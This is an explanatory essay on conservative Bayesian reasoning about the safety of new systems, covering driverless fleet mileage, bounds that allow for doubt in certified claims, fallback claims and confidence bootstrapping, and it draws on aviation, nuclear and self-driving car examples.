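In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) let the assessor hold the 90% belief about both versions. They rounded the human death rate to one per 100 million miles, so a car assessed by itself needs to drive 75.5 million miles without a death. If the old version has already done this, and the assessor is 95% sure that the new one is no worse, their formula gives about 51 million miles for the new version, about 25 million fewer than if it were assessed by itself.

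A longer record for the old version at first reduces the driving that the new version needs, but beyond about 460 million miles, a longer record increases it. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out that the new version is inadequate precisely when the old one was superb. Salako and colleagues expected readers to object, and advised assessors who get such absurd results to check whether their stated beliefs leave out something they know.

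There is good reason to expect some changes to improve safety. If engineers only add an independent safety monitor, the new system should fail only in situations where the old one would have failed. Moving to easier roads also helps if the car handles each type of situation as well as before and meets the dangerous types less often. Retraining is harder to defend because a safer controller can make a less safe car, as the simulator experiment by Terrosi and colleagues showed. Even 95% confidence that the retrained car is no worse than before therefore requires evidence about the complete car.

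### Driverless fleets in 2026

Waymo counts 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, reports that the fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it would have passed RAND's 275 million miles in July. The Strigini papers discussed above predate these figures, so the calculations below apply his approach but are not his assessment.

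The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent American research organisation, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate of crashes that a person would typically report to the police was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that the study covered crashes up to December 2024 and about 50 million driverless miles.

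The comparison took a lot of judgement. According to Walford (2026), in *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans*, the researchers removed duplicate reports and then discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes, for instance because the automation was off. They then had to decide which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Streetsblog USA (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, though differences in police reporting may explain part of the gap.

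Even so, the reductions in ordinary crashes and injuries are large, but the evidence on deaths is weaker. A fleet as deadly as the average American driver would have a 58% chance of covering 50 million miles without a death, so a clean record over that distance would show very little. Over 271.3 million miles, the same fleet would cause about three deaths on average and would have a 5% chance of causing none. A record with no deaths over that distance would just about meet RAND's standard, but with one death the fleet would need about 435 million miles to meet it. The result also depends on whether to count deaths that other drivers cause, and on whether a national average that includes rural highways is a fair comparison for city taxis.

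Serious injuries offer indirect evidence about deaths. According to Alvarez, Waymo says its cars had 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death over 220 million miles, or 45 fewer than human drivers would have had. That implies about 3 crashes instead of 48. This record makes a lower death rate likely, and an assessor could reasonably use it to support higher prior confidence. But it doesn't prove that deaths fall by the same proportion, because a car could avoid most human errors and still have a rare, lethal fault of its own.

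These totals are harder to interpret because they combine the records of many software versions. The fleet is now large enough to overcome much of this problem for injuries. Waymo's figures imply about 3 injury crashes a week at 4 million miles a week, compared with about 16 for human drivers, so a serious deterioration after an update should become visible within weeks. But at the human death rate, the same fleet would cause only about one death every 23 weeks. Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for about 16 months to reach RAND's 275 million miles with a single version.

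## How doubt about a safety claim changes the estimated risk

Regulators can't wait for hundreds of millions of accident-free miles before they approve each new system. For airliners, they judge how carefully the makers designed and verified the aircraft, and once they accept a safety claim on that basis, people generally treat it as true. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini argue that risk estimates should include the chance that the claim is false.

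One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Boeing's safety analyses had underestimated the danger from MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, as *Software is infrastructure* (2025) recounts. Most mistakes come to light less dramatically. When evidence shows that an approved aircraft may not be safe enough, the authorities issue an airworthiness directive, which EASA's *What are Airworthiness Directives?* describes as an order for action to restore an acceptable level of safety. (EASA is the European Union's aviation safety agency.)

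### The risk on the next flight

Suppose the makers claim that the probability of a catastrophic failure on one flight is at most qL. The assessor gives this claim a probability pL of being true. If it is false, the failure probability could be anything up to qH, the highest value that the assessor considers possible. Then

probability of an accident on the next flight ≤ pL·qL + (1 − pL)·qH

In the example that Bishop and colleagues give, the assessor is 99% confident in a claim of one in a billion, and sure that the true figure is no worse than one in a thousand. The bound is

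0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

or about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher than the claim. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is false. If the makers proved one in a trillion instead, with the same 99% confidence, the bound would fall by only about 0.01%. Halving the doubt to 0.5% would halve the bound. Before a system enters service, it is therefore more useful to look for mistakes in the safety argument than to make the claim stricter.

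In his 2025 talk, Strigini illustrated the bound with hypothetical figures for new airliner models. If 90% of new models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight and the other 10% have a probability of 10⁻², a passenger who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is faces a risk of up to about one in 1,000.

### How safe operation lowers the bound

Every accident-free flight makes it less likely that the aircraft is unsafe. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) worked out how quickly the bound on the estimated risk can be lowered as these flights accumulate. Strigini was not a co-author, but his later papers use the result, which is a form of conservative Bayesian inference.

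The assessor must change the worst-case assumption once the system has succeeded on a demand. Suppose the assessor is 80% confident that the system fails on at most one in 100,000 demands, and rules out no failure rate if that claim is false. The worst case is then a system that always fails, so the initial upper bound on the probability of failure is about 20%. A single success rules out such a system. An assessor who still treated it as the only alternative would have to conclude that the claim was true, although a system that fails half the time could easily have succeeded once.

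The assessor therefore has to work out a new worst case as the evidence grows. After 1,000 accident-free demands, the possibility that the system fails once in 100 demands is of little concern, because such a system would have had only about one chance in 23,000 of surviving. A system that fails once in 10,000 demands would probably have survived, but it isn't very dangerous. The worst case is now a system that fails about once in 900 demands, which is still quite dangerous and had a one in three chance of surviving.

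With that worst case, the bound is just under one in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues used this example in 2024 to show how slow the process can feel, since after 1,000 successes the bound is still nearly ten times the original claim. By the same formula, the bound falls to twice the claim after about 8,500 successes. A stricter claim starts to help at this stage, because the bound approaches qL but never falls below it.

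### Fallback claims

A fallback claim is a more modest safety claim that still holds if the main claim is wrong. Strigini also calls it a "backup claim". His example is engineers who claim 10⁻⁷ but could defend 10⁻⁴ on other grounds if that claim failed. The table shows the 80% example with an added fallback claim of one in 1,000, which is taken as certain.

| Accident-free demands | Bound without fallback | Bound with fallback |
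|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 4,800 |
| 10 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 4,800 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 5,200 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,600 | 1 in 10,600 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 54,000 | 1 in 54,000 |

The fallback greatly lowers the bound at first but makes no difference after about 1,000 demands, because by then experience has ruled out anything much worse than the fallback allows. Real fallback claims are uncertain too. If this one had a 1% chance of being false whenever the main claim was false, the initial bound would be about one in 450. That is still about 90 times lower than without the fallback, but most of the remaining risk comes from doubt about the fallback itself. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommended in their 2024 slides that engineers prepare several fallbacks, each claiming less than the last but with more confidence.

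Strigini used this to explain why regulators are happy when a safety analysis contains material that the main argument doesn't need, as many do. They are right to want this material, because it can limit the risk if the main claim is false. If that claim were certain, they would be wasting their time.

The licensing of Sizewell B shows how useful a more modest claim can be. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, the target for its software protection system was originally 10⁻⁴, but after experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough, a review of the whole plant found that 10⁻³ was sufficient.

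### Confidence bootstrapping

A regulator authorises months or years of operation, and applying the bound for one demand to every demand in that period can overstate the risk. In the 80% example, after 1,000 successes, this method gives a 38% chance of an accident in the next 5,000 demands. The true worst case is about 17%, because there is a good chance that the system is safe and will keep succeeding.

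Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculated this kind of risk directly in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. In what they call confidence bootstrapping, a developer starts with a few vehicles and uses each accident-free period to justify operating more of them.

The simplest version starts with a probability P that the system has no dangerous design faults. If it does have faults, it fails with some unknown probability q per demand. After an accident-free period, the confidence that a further period will also be free of accidents is

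[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(past + future)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^past]

where "past" and "future" are numbers of demands. The assessor uses whichever q makes the result lowest. With 90% prior confidence, the developer can be 94% confident of operating without an accident for five times as long as before. The worst case is a faulty system that had a 69% chance of surviving so far but has only a 16% chance of surviving the longer period.

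The developer needs less prior confidence for shorter steps. To reach 95% confidence in a period five times as long as the first, the developer needs to start with 92%. For a period of equal length, 82% is enough, and for one a fifth as long, 50% is enough.

Bishop and colleagues applied this to a small fleet of test cars. They supposed that the developer was 80% confident that the cars would cause no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres. Cars that safe are very unlikely to have an accident in a short trial. If the developer wants to be 90% confident of having no accident, each accident-free vehicle-month justifies three more. One car runs in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third, making 13 vehicle-months. These justify another 39, or about 4.3 months for the nine cars.

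When a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the growing fleet reaches the limit of its justified operation sooner. With a multiplier of five, one accident-free year justifies about another year and a half of operation, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size. After five accident-free years, the fleet can justify another 7.2 years, but only 5.8 if the factory then doubles its output. A developer who thinks this is too short can increase production in stages.

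The idea came from thinking about aircraft as well as cars. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how about 1,000 test flights can't justify confidence in the hundreds of millions or even a billion flights that an aircraft type may eventually make. They might justify confidence in the first six months of operation with a few aircraft, and that experience could then justify confidence in the next six months with more.

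### No guarantee for the fleet's whole life

Confidence bootstrapping may be enough to justify operating a simple machine in a controlled place for its whole life. If a mine runs a fixed number of self-driving trucks for 30 years, five accident-free years could justify running them for the other 25. But Strigini said in 2021 that for a model of self-driving car, a strong guarantee over the fleet's whole lifetime "cannot be had".

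Even acceptably safe cars eventually have accidents. A car model that causes one death per 100 million miles has about a 10% chance of causing one in its first 10 million miles, and a 50% chance by 70 million. Under the simple version of the method, one accident removes all confidence in the safety claim. This is reasonable very early on, when an accident would be alarming, but it makes the method useless for a large fleet. Bishop and colleagues left for future work the period after the first accident but before accidents are common enough for ordinary statistics.

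Cars are also too complex for anyone to be very confident that one is perfect. The developer can start from a very low failure probability instead, but the method then never predicts a lower one, so the predicted risk becomes large over millions of trips. Developers would have to keep adding other evidence, such as simulations and proofs of particular safety properties. The method also assumes that the car doesn't change, but Bishop and colleagues warned that attempts to fix a learned system may make it alternately better and worse, with no clear trend.

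### Why people treat verified claims as certain

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2023), in *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk*, called the belief that a verified claim is true a "current fiction" and suggested several reasons why people hold it. It simplifies decisions, and commercial and political pressures favour it because nobody wants to defend "gambling with people's lives". People may also accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents, but they are uneasy when told that this probability is itself uncertain. Many experts share this unease, although Bishop and colleagues think the distinction between uncertainty about accidents and uncertainty about their probability is often an illusion.

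They conceded that the fiction may benefit society by preventing some forms of corruption in the approval process. They did not say which forms. One possibility is that if regulators openly accepted 90% confidence, companies would start bargaining for 85%. In 2024 they added that the fiction certainly favours other forms of corruption.

Strigini said in 2025 that the problem "is not about human wickedness". Sophistry and regulators who serve the industry may well exist, but even the best people doing the best analysis can't be completely sure of such extreme claims. The 737 MAX fits this view less neatly, because *Software is infrastructure* blames a breakdown in safety culture and notes that the American regulator had delegated much of the certification to Boeing. The formula still works in such cases, so long as pL allows for misconduct as well as honest error. But the remedies differ,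 because independent checks, like those that American lawmakers strengthened in 2020, can raise pL by making misconduct less likely, while honest errors may get past independent checkers too.

Strigini and his colleagues mostly advise adding an explicit account of doubt to practices that already work. Aviation authorities monitor new aircraft closely and airlines introduce them gradually, but in the 2024 slides they find it surprising that this process is not part of formal certification. In the slides from 2023 and 2024, they advise regulators and companies to acknowledge the doubt, study how often past claims were wrong, keep monitoring strict and control the risk for the whole fleet. They also want safety arguments to state how confident the engineers are in each claim and to include fallbacks. They think newer industries should copy aviation's monitoring but not its theory. Britain's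 nuclear regulator is already closer to this approach, because it asks for independent measures to build confidence, including statistical testing, as well as evidence of good development.

### Where the numbers could come from

An assessor still has to find values for pL and qH. Bishop and colleagues suggest studying how often earlier safety claims were wrong, and how badly, which requires a long record. By the rule in the 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini, 98 similar designs with no false claims would justify 99% confidence in the claim for the next design. Aviation may have enough comparable designs, but driverless cars do not.

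Strigini listed a report on airworthiness directives as future work in June 2025, and it does not appear to have come out by December 2026. The report could show how often dangerous flaws get through certification. Estimating pL from the directives will be harder, because an aircraft may have met its numerical target despite the problem that led to a directive, and other flaws may never have been found.

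Another approach is to add up the doubts about the individual claims in the safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tried this on part of an argument that an advanced AI model could not carry out serious cyberattacks. Even 95% confidence in the conclusion requires far more than 95% confidence in the individual claims, which the paper considers extremely difficult to justify. If an argument needs 20 claims and each has a 1% chance of being false, the total doubt could be as high as 20%. The 80% in the example by Bishop and colleagues may therefore be generous for a complicated system.

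It is even harder to say how bad a system could be if its safety claim is false. A system can even be certain to fail, although assuming so sounds absurdly pessimistic. Bishop and colleagues (2022) point out that the first version of the control system for Europe's Ariane 5 was certain to destroy the rocket, and that early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

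Even so, a bound that assumes certain failure if the claim is wrong is not very informative about a particular system before it runs. With 90% confidence in a claimed accident risk of one in a million per flight, the bound for the first flight is about 10%, which is just the doubt about the claim. The 2011 paper acknowledged that bounds based only on prior beliefs are too conservative to be useful in practice. But an airliner makes many test flights before it carries passengers. If 1,000 of them were representative and free of accidents, the bound for the next flight would be about one in 25,000, which is still 40 times the claimed risk but low enough to be informative.

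After that much operation, the assessor no longer needs to guess qH, because the calculation finds the worst case that fits the record. A rough value of pL may also be good enough. In the example with a claim of one in 100,000, the bound after 1,000 successes is about one in 3,500 if the assessor started with 50% confidence, one in 10,600 with 80% and one in 73,000 with 99%. The bounds differ widely, but all three are above the claim, so the conclusion that early risk is higher than claimed doesn't depend on an exact pL.

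### Who takes the early risk

The first users face the highest estimated risk, and the evidence from their trips mostly benefits later users. On public roads, pedestrians and other drivers share that risk without having chosen to. In a talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Koopman objected that bootstrapping from test miles exposes road users to undue risk, even when it starts from a belief that the car is "probably perfect". He thought phased deployments had the same problem. The summary of the talk in *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) describes "safety testing" without a human driver in the car as unsafe.

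Strigini and his colleagues reply that small steps limit the risk to the public, and that nobody should start without good evidence from design, verification and simulation. Strigini added in 2021 that a manufacturer that is badly wrong still risks having its fleet grounded or recalled. A small fleet limits how many people a bad car can hurt before someone notices, but it doesn't make any individual trip safer. In the test-fleet example, the first car has no record, so the method guarantees only 80% confidence in its first month, less than the 90% required for every later step. A trained safety driver could reduce the danger during that month, although the record would then partly reflect the driver's skill.

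Koopman proposed bootstrapping on the safety case instead, so that a company expands its operations as its whole argument for safety gets stronger. Bishop and colleagues also want developers to keep gathering other evidence and to fit the calculation into a wider safety argument, but they are more willing to let accident-free driving justify the next step. Koopman (2024) also requires that risk not be shifted onto vulnerable groups, and treats this as separate from statistical safety. The bound can't show whether a car meets this requirement, because the bound averages over all trips, and a car could be safer on average but more dangerous to people in wheelchairs.
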